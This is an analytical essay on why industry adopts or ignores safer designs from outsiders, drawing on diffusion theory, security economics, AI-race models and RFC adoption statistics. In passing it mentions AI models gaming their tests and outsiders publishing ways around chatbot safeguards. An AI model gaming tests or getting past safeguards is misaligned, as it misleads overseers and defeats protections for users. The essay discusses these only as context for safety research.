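# When safer technical designs from outsiders are adopted by frontier industry, and when they are not

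## What a demonstration project is meant to achieve

A demonstration project is a working example of a technology, built to show that it is feasible in the hope that others will adopt it. In computing, many of these projects concern safety or security. For example, a university group writes an operating-system kernel and proves mathematically that it meets its specification, or a small nonprofit publishes a messaging protocol that hides conversations even from the company that carries them. Neither group controls the phones, browsers and servers most people use, so it can protect those people only if the companies that do control them copy its work. In AI, the same hope motivates LawZero, the nonprofit that the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio founded in 2025, and many of the independent researchers who publish techniques for making models safer.

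Groups like these are outsiders, meaning university teams, nonprofits, volunteer projects or public programmes that do not control the product they want to change. The frontier industry is the few firms whose products set practice in a field at a given time, such as browser makers in web security, or OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind in AI. The outsider offers a safer design, which is a technical design that removes or reduces a class of harm. A promise to test products before release does not count, because a company can drop it without changing any code.

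Adoption has three stages: implementation, when the design exists in a product; deployment, when the company ships it; and default use, when it works for ordinary users who never open the settings. A design can reach the first two stages without reaching the third. Microsoft's Outlook and Apple's Mail have for many years included S/MIME, a standard for encrypting and signing messages. But the sender must first obtain and install a personal certificate, and the recipient needs one too, so nearly all mail between ordinary people is sent without it. Counting the products that include S/MIME would therefore far overstate how much mail it protects.

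### From prototype to default

A theory of change is the series of steps by which a project is supposed to produce its effect. For a safer design, there are five steps. First, an outsider builds a working example. Second, the example refutes the claim that the design is impossible or costs too much. Third, the outsider supplies code and know-how. Fourth, people with influence over a company, whether its own engineers, its customers or a regulator, use the example to argue for the design. Finally, the company rebuilds the design to fit its own product and turns it on by default.

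The example is hardest to build when outsiders can't modify the company's product. Anyone can download and modify the source code of a major browser, but outsiders can't do this with a commercial language model whose weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) are secret. They usually work on smaller, open models instead and hope that the results carry over. *Let's have more partial insiders* recommends getting promising results on an open model first, then asking a company for permission to replicate them on its closed one. Paid access to the closed model does not always help. In the discussion under Nardo (2026), *Model access for third-parties*, a researcher in AI control, the study of how to contain models that may be misbehaving, complained that the companies' filters against cyberattacks had become "a huge issue" for that work.

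The second link requires answering two objections, that the safer design is impossible and that it is too expensive. One working example is enough to refute the first. The second is about the safety cost, which is whatever the adopter gives up in speed, money, capability or time, and which AI researchers often call the alignment tax. Only measurements on the adopter's workload, at the adopter's scale, can answer it. A ten per cent slowdown matters little in a doctoral thesis, but a company with a hundred thousand servers would have to buy roughly ten thousand more to make up for it.

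The company's stated objection may also not be its real one. *On closed-door AI safety research*, a partly speculative essay on why AI companies leave safety work unpublished, suggests that a company has a reason to keep quiet about an effective but costly technique it discovers, since critics would ask why the company does not use it. The essay infers this from incentives and documents no instance. If it is right, a public demonstration is useful both for persuading the company and for making the technique known when the company would rather keep quiet about it.

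Code and know-how fail to transfer when the outsider does not know the system they must fit into. Tan (2026) supposes that AI companies hold an "internal warehouse" of alignment science (work on making models pursue the aims their developers intend) that they can never publish because it reveals too much about how they train their models. An outsider then has to guess at the training process it is designing for. It may duplicate work the company has already done, or neglect an obvious research direction because it wrongly assumes the company is pursuing it.

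The example needs an advocate at the fourth link. The most direct advocate is a champion inside the company, an employee or team that wants the design and works to bring it in. Champions can leave, or lose the dispute over who will spend time on the work. Customers can press for a safer product only if they can tell that it is safer, which is hard when the benefit is an accident that does not happen. A working example helps regulators because a company can hardly claim that a rule is impossible to meet when a small nonprofit already meets it, but regulators have to understand the technical argument well enough to write the rule.

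Outsiders can also take the cruder approach of demonstrating a harm and leaving the remedy to the company. Academics, government testers and hobbyists who published ways around chatbots' safeguards arguably pushed companies into strengthening them. But this is little evidence of whether a company would have adopted a ready-made defence from the same people.

Even a willing company may adopt a safer design only in part. It may put the design in one minor product, ship it switched off, or rebuild it under the same name in a weaker form that no longer provides the protection.

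Good prototypes often go unadopted because all five links in the chain have to hold. If each link held seven times in ten, independently of the others, the whole chain would hold about one time in six (0.7⁵ ≈ 0.17). Even at nine times in ten, it would fail about two times in five. These figures are only illustrative, and real links are not independent, since an energetic champion can find the missing know-how, measure the cost and argue for the default setting. The fourth link is also easier to satisfy than the rest because any one of its three routes is enough. If champions, customers and regulators each had an independent three-in-ten chance of moving a company, at least one would succeed about two times in three.

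### Whether outsiders can still do this in AI

Some people in AI safety circles in 2026 think that what a demonstration project is meant to achieve depends on the company. In their view, employees at a responsible company have nearly every advantage over outsiders. Employees know which techniques the company already uses and how well those work, they have more computing power and better models, and they can decide what goes into the product. People who hold this view estimate that employees are 3 to 100 times as productive as outsiders at reducing the company's own risks, and they advise outsiders who want to do that work to apply for a job. Nobody has measured the ratio, and the range is so wide that it indicates little more than that employees have the advantage.

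On the same view, outsiders have a larger role when a company is careless as a whole but employs perhaps ten to thirty safety-minded people who control about 3 per cent of its computing power. Those few will be too busy implementing techniques to invent and refine them. Outsiders can develop the techniques using open models and public access, then pass them to the people inside. This is the five-link chain with inside champions at its centre. Nardo lists Redwood Research, Truthful AI and FAR.AI among the groups that already develop techniques for export to the companies.

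Where a company has no such employees, it will adopt an outside technique only if the technique makes the product better or cheaper as well as safer, which researchers call a negative alignment tax. The view here is very pessimistic, for two reasons. First, the company is probably ahead of the outsiders technically, so they would have to outdo it in its own area of expertise. Second, a technique protects only the models that the company trains with it. A reckless company will use those models to build a more capable successor, whose safety then depends on somebody, perhaps the models themselves, finding another technique just as attractive to the company.

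The second ground also applies to a company's own safety team, which faces the same problem with the next model, so it is a reason to doubt any single fix, whoever invents it. The first ground is stronger, but much of the employees' lead comes from things that companies choose to share or withhold. Nardo expects the best publicly sold models to lag three to six months behind the best internal ones, and argues that closing this gap might help outside groups more than a tenfold increase in staff. This argument relies on a forecast in which AI speeds up AI research at an accelerating rate. When the newest internal model in the forecast makes software research 84 times faster, the model from three months earlier makes it only 9 times faster. Nardo warns that this probably overstates the gap, since outsiders will do much work that AI accelerates less than programming.

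The line between insiders and outsiders is also less sharp than the productivity argument assumes. A job at an AI company usually brings access to a model's weights, free computing power, knowledge of the company's plans and a voice in its decisions. *Let's have more partial insiders* points to people who have some of these without being employees, including auditors such as METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models, and the UK government's AI Security Institute. In exchange, they may have to accept confidentiality agreements and limits on what they can publish. They are still outsiders when it comes to adoption, because the company decides what ships.

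A commenter on Nardo's essay adds that only one company can be in the lead when safety work matters most, and the safety staff of all the others will then be outsiders to it. If so, most of the good safety work will happen outside the leading company, and people who now think of themselves as insiders will have a practical reason to ask whether a company will adopt a design from outside.

All of these arguments are based on what people in a given position could do, and they contain almost no evidence on how often companies have adopted outside designs.

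### If only the careful companies adopt

Another objection accepts that outsiders can get their designs adopted, but says that adoption may do harm. Its proponents argue that without regulation, companies can choose whether to use safety research. Cautious companies adopt each new safeguard and slow down a little, while reckless ones ignore it. Better models attract more investment and do more of the work of building their successors, so a small lead grows. The leading company therefore ends up more reckless than it would have been without the outsiders' work. The proponents conclude that the field should spend more on lobbying, advocacy and policy, ideally with additional money but otherwise with money from the technical research budget.

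They consider the claim that caution slows a company down the weakest step in their argument. They note that the leading AI companies had similar capabilities despite large differences in the companies' approaches to safety, though they do not expect this to last. As an example of how caution can hurt a company, they cite the US government's designation of Anthropic as a supply-chain risk after a dispute with the Defense Department. But that dispute was about policy, specifically what a customer could do with the product, so it isn't evidence of the disadvantages of a technical design.

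Some safer designs give the company that adopts them a competitive advantage. A method that stops a model from gaming its tests, for example, also makes the model more useful to paying customers. *On closed-door AI safety research* lists this advantage as a reason companies might keep such methods to themselves. The essay also describes interviews by Sandhaus and colleagues (April 2025) with people in the self-driving car industry, who regarded their safety knowledge as a competitive advantage and were reluctant to share crash data. This secrecy also leads to uneven adoption, which outsiders can remedy because a design that a university publishes is available to every company at once.

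The critics' proposed remedy, safety rules that bind every company, also depends on technical research. A regulator needs safeguards to require, and companies will resist the requirement less if somebody has already made those safeguards cheap. The objection therefore holds in fewer cases than its proponents intend. It applies to designs whose safety adds substantial cost, in a field where no government or other powerful body will demand them. In those cases it is a serious worry, and a project that expects a high safety cost should be able to say who will eventually impose the design on unwilling companies.

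### Telling success from coincidence

Suppose an outsider publishes a design and a large company later turns on something similar by default. The project did some good only if the company would otherwise have acted later, done it less well, or not acted at all. The natural measure is the time gained. If a billion people get a protection three years sooner than they otherwise would have, the project has added three billion person-years of protection. It has added none if the company was going to ship the same thing at the same time anyway, even if the company credits the outsider.

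Estimating when a company would have acted on its own requires knowing what was happening inside it, which AI companies make difficult. Calvin French-Owen, a former OpenAI employee, wrote in July 2025 that most of the company's safety work goes unpublished. In April of that year, the Financial Times reported that Google DeepMind was holding back "strategic" papers on generative AI for six months. *On closed-door AI safety research* collects these accounts but also cites Leo Gao, an OpenAI researcher, who stated that the company publishes most of its work relevant to existential risk, and Steven Adler, a former employee, who recalled pushback against publishing such research. Secrecy can make an outsider's influence look larger or smaller than it was. An outsider may take credit for something that employees had invented independently a year before, or a company may use an outsider's idea and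 leave no trace that a historian could find.

Slow adoption also makes projects hard to evaluate. Funders tend to judge a project after two or three years, when a design that needs new hardware or a new programming language has barely begun to spread. If half of the designs that eventually succeed take more than ten years to reach ordinary users, an evaluation at year five will count at least half of the successes as failures. It is just as easy to mistake a failed project for a slow one, because its supporters can always say it needs more time.

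People also tend to remember the designs that succeeded, which can make it hard to tell what led to adoption. Suppose companies adopted ten safer designs that became famous, nine of which had free, open code, and passed over a hundred that were forgotten, ninety of which also had open code. Then 9 of the 99 open designs were adopted, and 1 of the 11 closed ones. The rate is one in eleven for both, so open code made no difference, but nobody could have found this out by studying only the ten famous designs. The eight conditions for adoption that theory and history suggest could be misleading for the same reason, unless somebody also checks them against designs that worked but that the industry did not adopt.

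## What economic and diffusion theory predicts

The best-known theory of why some inventions spread and others do not comes from the American sociologist Everett Rogers, who published *Diffusion of Innovations* in 1962. Rogers argued that people's response to an innovation depends on how they perceive it, and he identified five perceived attributes. Relative advantage is how much better the innovation seems than what it replaces. *Integrating Models of Diffusion and Behavior to Predict Innovation Adoption* lists lower cost, greater convenience and more prestige as possible advantages. Compatibility is how well the innovation fits the adopter's values, past experience and needs. Complexity is how hard it seems to understand and use, and it is the only one of the five that slows adoption. Trialability is how easily the adopter can experiment with the innovation before committing, and observability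 is how easily other people can see the results.

An outsider can reduce a design's complexity and improve its compatibility and trialability. For example, it can write a shorter manual, keep existing file formats, and let a company try the design on one server in a thousand. Even heavy equipment can be tried on a small scale. Solar panels are hard to sample, but *Recognizing the preventive quality in the adoption of innovations*, a study of solar power in Finland, points out that an owner can install them at one site before moving on to others.

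Relative advantage and observability are harder to improve, because the benefit of a safer design is that accidents do not happen. Rogers (2002), in *Diffusion of preventive innovations*, observed that preventive innovations spread slowly, partly because the reward comes late. *The diffusion of innovations perspective* (2010) includes burglar alarms and flood insurance among its examples. Someone who buys an alarm and never has a burglary cannot tell whether the alarm helped. A company that installs a defence against an attack nobody has yet tried is in the same position, and its engineers have to justify the expense again at every budget round.

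The five attributes explain 49 to 87 per cent of the variance in adoption rates, according to *Exploring Perceptions of Colorectal Cancer and Fecal Immunochemical Testing Among African Americans*, which applied the theory to cancer screening. That range probably overstates how well the theory explains adoption by companies. People tend to think well of what they have already adopted, so favourable perceptions may partly result from adoption. A browser maker also decides once for hundreds of millions of users, most of whom never perceive the design. *A diffusion of innovations measurement scale* adds a sixth attribute, reinvention, which suits companies better because they usually rebuild what they adopt.

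### Who pays when security fails

Rogers's attributes describe how an innovation looks to whoever is choosing it. Ross Anderson, a computer scientist at Cambridge, asked who suffers when the choice is bad. His *Why Information Security is Hard* (2001) argued that perverse incentives cause at least as much insecurity as technical failings do. In his first example, fraud at cash machines, American banks had to prove the customer wrong when a withdrawal was disputed. In Britain, Norway and the Netherlands, the customer had to prove the bank wrong, which was almost impossible, and banks there grew careless and eventually suffered epidemics of fraud. American banks suffered much less fraud even though they spent less on security. A comparison of four countries is normally thin evidence, but the spending figures at least rule out the simplest alternative explanation, that American banks were buying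 more protection.

The incentive is weaker still when the victims are strangers. Anderson cites the economist Hal Varian's example of a computer owner who might pay $100 for software that protects the machine, but hardly $1 to stop intruders from using it to attack Amazon. Varian proposed charging the operators of the networks that the attacks came from, who could then press their customers to install protection. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes the same problem in AI. When someone uses a model to make sexual images of a person without consent, this harms the person depicted and not the model's developer, so the developer has too little reason to spend money on prevention.

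Anderson used economist George Akerlof's argument about used cars to show what happens when customers can't tell which product is safer. Suppose a town has 100 good cars worth $3,000 each and 100 bad ones worth $1,000 each, and only the sellers know which is which. Buyers who assume even odds will offer $2,000. Owners of good cars won't sell at that price, and once buyers notice that only bad cars are for sale, the price falls to $1,000. Independent testing is less helpful when the vendor chooses and pays the tester, as under the Common Criteria, an international scheme for certifying security products, because the vendor can look for a lenient one. Anderson had been involved in about half a dozen disputed evaluations and found the scheme unsatisfactory in all of them.

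He also thought it rational for software companies to release insecure products. When a product becomes more valuable as more people use it, an early lead can decide the whole market, which explains the attitude he attributed to Microsoft: "we'll ship it on Tuesday and get it right by version 3". Strict security would also have made work harder for the outside programmers whose applications drew customers to Windows. The drawbacks of a safer design therefore include any trouble it causes for a platform's outside developers, and testing an academic prototype that has no outside developers will not reveal them.

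### The adoption rule

A simple rule combines private benefit, the influence of other adopters and cost. An organisation adopts a design when

b + e × n > c

where b is the benefit it gets by adopting alone, e is the extra benefit from each other adopter, n is the number of others that have already adopted, and c is the cost. Ozment and Schechter (2006), in *Bootstrapping the Adoption of Internet Security Protocols*, use a more general version in which the benefit can depend on exactly who the other adopters are.

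Suppose ten firms can each adopt a design that costs 3, is worth nothing to a firm that adopts it alone, and gains 0.5 in value for each other adopter. If all ten adopted it, each would get 4.5 for a cost of 3. But the first adopter would pay 3 and get no benefit. With six other adopters the benefit only equals the cost, so no firm adopts until seven others have. A subsidy of 2 for every adopter would lower the cost to 1 and the number of other adopters needed to three. A design worth 4 to a firm that adopts it alone spreads without a subsidy, because even the first adopter gains more than it pays.

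A technology reaches critical mass when it has enough adopters to spread by itself. *Towards the Adoption of Anti-spoofing Protocols* (2017) applies the term to defences against forged email. *On incremental deployability* (2018) compares adoption to a stag hunt, a game in which hunters can catch a stag together, but each is tempted to settle for smaller prey for fear that the others will leave. The hunt can fail even if no hunter is selfish or badly informed.

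IPv6, the replacement for the internet's original addressing system, stayed below critical mass for about fourteen years. Guérin (2018), in *Network Technology Adoption*, describes how internet providers, websites and equipment makers each waited for the others after engineers published the standard in December 1995. By 2009, about 23,000 networks used the old system and 515 used the new one. Adoption picked up when the old addresses ran out, governments issued mandates and IPv6 equipment worked as well as older equipment. Guérin describes three ways to have encouraged adoption sooner, which were raising the benefit of the new system, lowering the cost of switching, and making the old system worse or more expensive. He warns that the last might have endangered the internet itself, which still had competitors in the 1990s.

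Other people's adoption can also reduce the benefit of adopting, a possibility that Ozment and Schechter exclude by assumption. *An Analytical Approach to the Adoption of Asymmetric Bidirectional Firewalls* (2012) models internet providers whose firewalls stop attacks from leaving their networks as well as entering. A provider whose neighbours have such firewalls receives fewer attacks and needs its own less, so making the firewalls better at blocking outgoing attacks can reduce the number of providers that install them. In the ten-firm example, suppose that the private gain is 4, the cost is 3, and each other adopter subtracts 0.5 from the gain. Two firms adopt and the other eight free-ride.

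### When a rival gains from caution

The rule so far ignores competition. Consider two rival firms and the design with a private gain of 4, a cost of 3 and a gain of 0.5 if the other firm adopts too. Now suppose that the design slows a product down, and that if only one firm adopts, it loses customers worth 2 to its rival. The net result for each firm is then:

| | Rival adopts | Rival does not adopt |
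|---|---|---|
| **Firm adopts** | 1.5 | −1 |
| **Firm does not adopt** | 2 | 0 |

Each firm earns more by refusing, whatever its rival does, although both would be better off if both adopted than if both refused. Competition raises the cost of adopting alone from 3 to 5, so neither firm adopts a design that it would have adopted without a rival. A rule that binds both firms solves the problem, since neither then loses customers to the other. An outsider could also solve it by improving the design until it costs less than 2, which would make adopting more profitable whatever the rival does. Without a rival, any cost below 4 would be low enough.

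Models of AI development contain the same mechanism. In one by Armstrong and colleagues (2016), summarised in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026), a larger prize for arriving first weakens the incentive to be careful. People behave roughly this way in the laboratory. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), players who were behind in a simulated race were more likely to choose unsafe development, and players also adjusted to their opponent's last move. Volunteers in a game are a poor proxy for a company's board, but the result suggests that an industry's trailing firms will be the hardest to persuade to adopt safer designs.

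Competing firms can still have a profit motive for safety. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) models two firms whose profits would both end in a disaster. If the firms are evenly matched and care only about profit, both pause as long as their technology is not too far beyond what is safe, but they race past that point. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models a developer that sells a language model to competing companies, which build products on it. Competition generally pushes those companies to invest more in safety than would maximise the industry's profits, but the developer may invest too little because it does not collect the full value of the safety it provides. If Tsoy is right, an outsider whose design has to go into the model itself must persuade the developer, which has the weaker incentive to invest in safety.

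### Getting the first adopters to move

Ozment and Schechter list six ways to reach critical mass, which can be illustrated with the ten firms that have no private benefit and a cost of 3. A global mandate fines every firm that refuses to adopt the design, and a fine above 3 makes adoption worthwhile even for the first firm. A partial mandate binds only seven firms and relies on the other three to follow. Bundling attaches the design to something else that firms want, which supplies the missing private benefit. Subnetwork adoption starts with a single organisation large enough to benefit from using the design internally, as companies first bought fax machines to connect their own offices. Coordination has firms agree to adopt together, and a subsidy lowers the cost.

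These strategies had mixed results in the cases that Ozment and Schechter examined. SSH, a secure way to log in to a remote computer, spread through subnetworks. Its users mostly connected to their own employer's machines, the new command worked much like the one it replaced, and administrators already feared that intruders were stealing passwords. IPsec, which can encrypt any internet traffic, was also adopted inside organisations, for the private networks that let staff connect from outside, but it did not spread further. Visa and Mastercard imposed a partial mandate by requiring online shops to encrypt their web pages. Shops complied, but the mandate covered too few sites for encryption to reach critical mass. In 2006 there were fewer than 300,000 certificates for encrypted sites, compared with 40 million names ending in .com.

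Designs that prove who sent a message have an extra difficulty. Suppose Bob checks email signatures and receives an unsigned message from Alice. If he accepts it, a forger can get through by leaving off the signature, but if he rejects it, he also has to reject legitimate mail from everyone who has not adopted signatures. Bob needs a trustworthy way to find out whether Alice signs her mail, and the internet had none. Ozment and Schechter hoped that DNSSEC, a system for signing the internet's directory of names, would provide one, and they expected a combination of subsidies, bundling and a partial mandate to get it adopted.

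How many initial adopters a design needs to spread, and which ones, depends on the shape of the network. Chan, Dash and colleagues (2006), in *Modeling Adoptability of Secure BGP Protocols*, studied this for the Border Gateway Protocol (BGP), which the internet's component networks use to announce which addresses they can reach. A dishonest operator can announce false routes to divert other people's traffic to its own network. Researchers had proposed many secure versions of BGP, but no internet provider had adopted any.

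Chan and colleagues mapped the internet from routing records, chose a group of networks to adopt first, and simulated the other networks' decisions in rounds until no more adopted. A network adopted if the share of its traffic that a single attacker could not divert would rise by more than a fixed threshold, which represented the cost of switching. When the 25 best-connected networks adopted first, S-BGP, the earliest of the secure versions, spread to practically the whole internet if the threshold was just under 2.3 percentage points, but to almost no others if it was just over. Each adoption makes adopting more attractive to other networks, so a small difference in cost can determine whether the protocol spreads.

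Which networks adopted first mattered more than how many did. When the 25 central networks went first, the design could spread even when adoption cost much more than it could when all US government or all US university networks went first, although those groups were about ten times as large. An outsider's natural first users are other universities, which were a poor group to start with in this simulation.

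Stronger protection helped adoption only if early adopters could benefit from it. When the simulated attacker could read routing messages everywhere, designs that checked only the owner of an address and the first step of the route spread almost as well as designs that protected the whole route. When the attacker saw only the messages sent to its own network, which is more realistic, S-BGP could spread at roughly ten times the highest cost at which weaker designs could. Chan and colleagues also suggested splitting a design into stages that each pay for themselves, so that no network has to make one large, unprofitable change.

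They warned against reading their results as forecasts. Nobody can convert the 2.3 points into dollars, and a real provider's decision involves politics and business strategy, which the simulation omits. They also gave every network the same switching cost relative to its traffic, which probably makes the boundary between success and failure sharper than it would be among real companies.

### What internet engineers learned from past protocols

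In *What Makes for a Successful Protocol?*, Thaler and Aboba (2008) examined eight historical cases for the Internet Architecture Board, a committee that oversees internet standards. Most of the cases compared a protocol with its competitors. They ranked two factors highest, meeting a real need and incremental deployability, which means that early adopters benefit even if the rest of the internet does not take part. When competitors were equal on both, open specifications and freely available code made the difference. They found that good technical design had "minimal impact on initial success".

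WEP, the first encryption standard for Wi-Fi, is their clearest example. It used its cipher incorrectly and was insecure, but there was no alternative, and the owner of a wireless network could switch it on without asking anybody. IP version 4, the basis of today's internet, beat IPX, an arguably better-designed rival. A US defence research agency had paid for an IP implementation in BSD, an openly available operating system, and other developers adopted the code. Multicast, an efficient way to send one video stream to many viewers, failed between networks because every router along the path had to support it. Network operators would have borne much of the cost, while the makers of video applications got most of the benefit. Anderson complained of a similar mismatch between banks and their customers.

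Thaler and Aboba also found that security flaws do little to hold back a new protocol, since attackers have little interest in anything that few people use. The web spread widely while sending passwords unencrypted. An outsider's safer design therefore gains little advantage early on, when users are still choosing, and by the time attacks make safety valuable, the less safe product is already widely used. As a result, most safer designs are modifications to an existing system and have to work with it.

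There are two reasons for caution about this ranking. Thaler and Aboba drew their factors from the same eight cases they used to illustrate them, a weakness that Guérin and colleagues later addressed with a statistical study of a larger sample. Chan and colleagues also argued that incremental deployability is neither sufficient nor necessary, because early adopters may gain something but less than the cost of switching, and a clearly better technology with low switching costs can attract enough early users without being incrementally deployable.

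### Eight conditions

Together, these theories suggest eight conditions that make a company more likely to adopt a safer design from outside. The last column gives each condition's place in the adoption rule.

| Condition | It holds when | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Private benefit | The adopter gains something for itself even if nobody else adopts | Raises b |
| Low safety cost | The adopter gives up little speed, money, capability or time on its own workload | Lowers c |
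| Compatibility | The design works with existing products, so adopters can switch gradually | Lowers c and the need for other adopters |
| Free usable code | Anyone may use a working implementation, and it is good enough to build a product on | Lowers c |
| Few gatekeepers | A handful of organisations can change practice for most users | Cuts the number of decisions needed |
| Inside champion | An employee or team at the company wants the design and does the work of bringing it in | Outside the rule |
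| Trigger event | An attack, scandal or emergency suddenly makes the old design costly to keep | Penalises standing still |
| Mandate | A government, standards body or gatekeeper requires the design | Penalises refusal |

The rule leaves out the champion because it treats a company as one decision-maker that knows its own costs and benefits. In practice, someone has to work those out, and a design whose benefits exceed its costs can wait for years because nobody has the job of checking. Thaler and Aboba come closest to including a champion as a condition when they advise engineers to ask whether anyone is ready to implement a new protocol.

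Incremental deployability has no row of its own because it combines private benefit with compatibility. Technical quality has no row because designs that do not work are not candidates for adoption, and Thaler and Aboba found that among designs that do work, quality made little difference at first.

The conditions are not independent. A scandal often leads to a mandate, and free code makes a champion's job easier, so a design that meets six conditions does not necessarily have better prospects than one that meets three. Private benefit and safety cost also matter only relative to each other, since a company will accept a large cost for a larger gain.

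## Statistical studies of which internet protocols were taken up

Thaler and Aboba drew their lessons from eight protocols, but the internet has thousands. Engineers describe them in documents called Requests for Comments (RFCs). Most new RFCs come from the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which Perkins (2024), in *An Empirical Analysis of the Internet Engineering Task Force with Computational Methods*, calls the internet's premier technical standards body. Anyone may take part, and companies, universities, governments and civil society groups all do. An RFC begins as an Internet-Draft, which anyone can post. A working group may then adopt the draft, argue about it by email and revise it many times before publication.

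Companies are free to ignore an RFC, and they ignore many of them. The series therefore includes failures as well as successes.

### Sorting 251 RFCs into successes and failures

In *Why didn't my (great!) protocol get adopted?* (2015), Nikkhah, Dovrolis and Guérin looked for features that distinguish successful protocols from failures. They and Aman Mangal published a fuller analysis, *A Statistical Exploration of Protocol Adoption*, in 2017. According to Guérin, they started with about 2,500 RFCs that were standards or proposed standards, sampled about 450 from six technical areas in proportion to each area's size, and kept 251, dating from 1983 to 2011, after cleaning the data.

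Experts labelled an RFC a success if its intended audience had widely adopted it. This roughly means deployment, and a protocol could qualify without being on by default. The experts also recorded whether the protocol was new or extended an older one, whether it competed with an established one, how much of the internet had to change to use it, and whether it improved security, speed or scalability. In a random sample of 200 RFCs, about 60 per cent were successes.

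The best predictor of success was adding value to other protocols, for example by giving applications a service to build on. The strongest predictors of failure were facing an established rival and breaking compatibility with an earlier version. In the 2015 analysis, backward compatibility was crucial for extensions and new versions but not for entirely new protocols, which have no earlier version to be compatible with. Better performance mattered most for data-plane protocols, which carry the data itself.

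The results on security were mixed. Among new application and transport protocols, Nikkhah and colleagues found that extensions aimed at security were the most likely to fail. But in the 2017 analysis, improving security or scalability raised the odds of success for protocols that route traffic or help operators run their networks. Guérin finds this intuitive, because those protocols are part of the internet's infrastructure. Another possible reason, based on Anderson's argument about who bears the losses from failures, is that an operator loses business when its own network goes down. But neither analysis measured who bears those losses, and the secure versions of BGP were not adopted even though they improved routing security.

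The 2017 model estimated that IPv6 had a 1.5 per cent chance of success. IPv6 was incompatible with its predecessor, required changes to other protocols and needed the whole internet to adopt it. A hypothetical protocol without those three handicaps had a 75 per cent chance. Yet by the time Guérin presented these figures in 2018, 28 per cent of the thousand most popular websites supported IPv6. The model predicts whether a protocol will succeed but not how long it will take, so it cannot distinguish a design that will fail from one that will take twenty-five years to succeed.

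### Adding authors and emails

McQuistin, Karan and colleagues (2021), in *Characterising the IETF Through the Lens of RFC Deployment*, reused the experts' labels to study whether it matters to deployment who writes an RFC and how people discuss it. They had full records for 155 of the 251 RFCs. They kept the original features and added the number of drafts, the authors' employers and continents, the text's topics, and the amount of email that authors received from newcomers and veterans.

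Prediction quality was measured by AUC, the probability that a model ranks a randomly chosen success above a randomly chosen failure. Random guessing scores 0.5. On the 155 RFCs, the original features gave an AUC of 0.62. With the new features, a logistic regression scored 0.82 and a decision tree, which sorts RFCs by a series of simple questions, scored 0.84.

Feature selection probably inflated part of this improvement. McQuistin and colleagues began with 177 features for 155 RFCs. They discarded many using statistical tests, then added features to the final set one at a time until the AUC stopped rising. They tested the model by predicting each RFC's outcome from the other 154, but they do not say whether they reselected the features each time. If they selected them once, using all 155 RFCs, then each RFC had already influenced the choice of features used to predict its outcome. Without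 the final round of selection, the regression had an AUC of 0.72.

Some of the features are also known too late to help a designer. One is the number of citations from other RFCs in the year after publication, which is more likely an early sign of success than a cause of it.

The table shows six of their results. Positive coefficients are associated with success and negative ones with failure. The p-value is the probability of getting a coefficient at least that far from zero if the true value were zero.

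| Feature of the RFC | Coefficient | p | Implied successes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adds value to other protocols | 0.78 | 0.009 | 35 of 51 |
| New, with no established rival | 0.61 | 0.039 | 33 of 51 |
| Only the two ends of a connection must change | 0.59 | 0.035 | 36 of 56 |
| Unbounded scope: the whole internet may have to change | −1.10 | 0.033 | 5 of 20 |
| Improves security | 0.38 | 0.25 | 22 of 37 |
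| Has an academic author | −0.09 | 0.84 | 11 of 23 |

A coefficient in a logistic regression is the natural logarithm of an odds ratio, where the odds are successes divided by failures. The coefficient of 0.78 would usually be read as meaning that adding value to other protocols multiplies the odds of success by about 2.2, since e^0.78 ≈ 2.2.

But the published numbers fit a slightly different reading, in which the regression handled each feature alone and without a baseline. Each coefficient in the table equals the logarithm of successes over failures among only the RFCs with that feature. For example, 0.78 is the logarithm of 35/16, and those counts also reproduce the p-value of 0.009. The last column of the table gives the counts recovered in this way. One pair of counts can be checked, because McQuistin and colleagues mention elsewhere that 17 of the RFCs had an author in Asia. The coefficient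 for that feature, −0.88, implies 5 successes and 12 failures, which add up to 17.

If this is right, 2.2 is the odds of success for RFCs that add value, and the odds ratio also depends on how often the other RFCs succeeded. The score of a model that always guesses "success" implies that 88 of the 155 RFCs succeeded. Of the RFCs that do not add value, 53 therefore succeeded and 51 failed, so the odds ratio is about 2.1, almost the same as under the usual reading.

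The change matters more for other features, because the p-values then test whether RFCs with a feature succeed more than half the time, although 57 per cent of all the RFCs succeeded. New protocols without a rival succeeded 65 per cent of the time and the remaining RFCs 53 per cent, a gap that chance would produce about one time in six. RFCs with unbounded scope succeeded 25 per cent of the time, against 61 per cent for the rest, which is a worse result than the coefficient suggests. It is the most worrying result in the table for an outsider whose design needs the whole internet to change.

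RFCs that improve security succeeded 59 per cent of the time, about the same as other RFCs. This is compatible with the earlier finding about security extensions, which covered only some areas of the internet. RFCs that improve security could succeed less often in those areas and more often in routing, so that the two effects cancel out, but 37 RFCs are too few to tell.

Having an academic author made no detectable difference to success either. But with 11 successes in 23, the true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 29 to 67 per cent, so the data can't rule out a serious disadvantage. The category is also broad, covering any RFC with at least one author whose employer has "University", "Institute" or "College" in its name, even if Cisco engineers wrote most of the text.

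McQuistin and colleagues report two coefficients for RFCs that replace an older one, 1.53 in one list and 0.53 in another, both with a p-value of 0.001. The smaller figure looks like a misprint with the leading digit missing. The other coefficients agree between the lists, and 0.53 could reach that p-value only if nearly every RFC in the sample replaced an older one. The larger figure implies a success rate of about 82 per cent, the highest of any feature in the study. Engineers seldom revise a protocol that nobody uses, so much of this success is probably due to the earlier version. The result still suggests that a safer design is more likely to be adopted as the next version of something popular than as a separate product.

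### Designs that never became RFCs

All of these success rates describe designs that had already made it through the IETF's process. In *Behind the drafts*, Ramirez (2025) counted 6,971 email discussions of drafts between 2000 and 2023, of which 2,350, about a third, did not end in an RFC. The count includes only discussions with at least 30 messages, so it omits drafts that attracted little interest. In *Making an RFC in Today's IETF*, Huston (2024) reported that the IETF's repository held 2,185 drafts in February 2024, and that they had been there for an average of 825 days.

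Leaving out these designs could hide the disadvantage that matters to outsiders, a lower chance of being published. Suppose universities and companies each propose 100 designs, the IETF publishes 20 from universities and 60 from companies, and industry deploys half of each group's published designs. A study of RFCs would find a 50 per cent success rate for both groups, even though industry deployed 30 of the companies' proposals and only 10 of the universities'.

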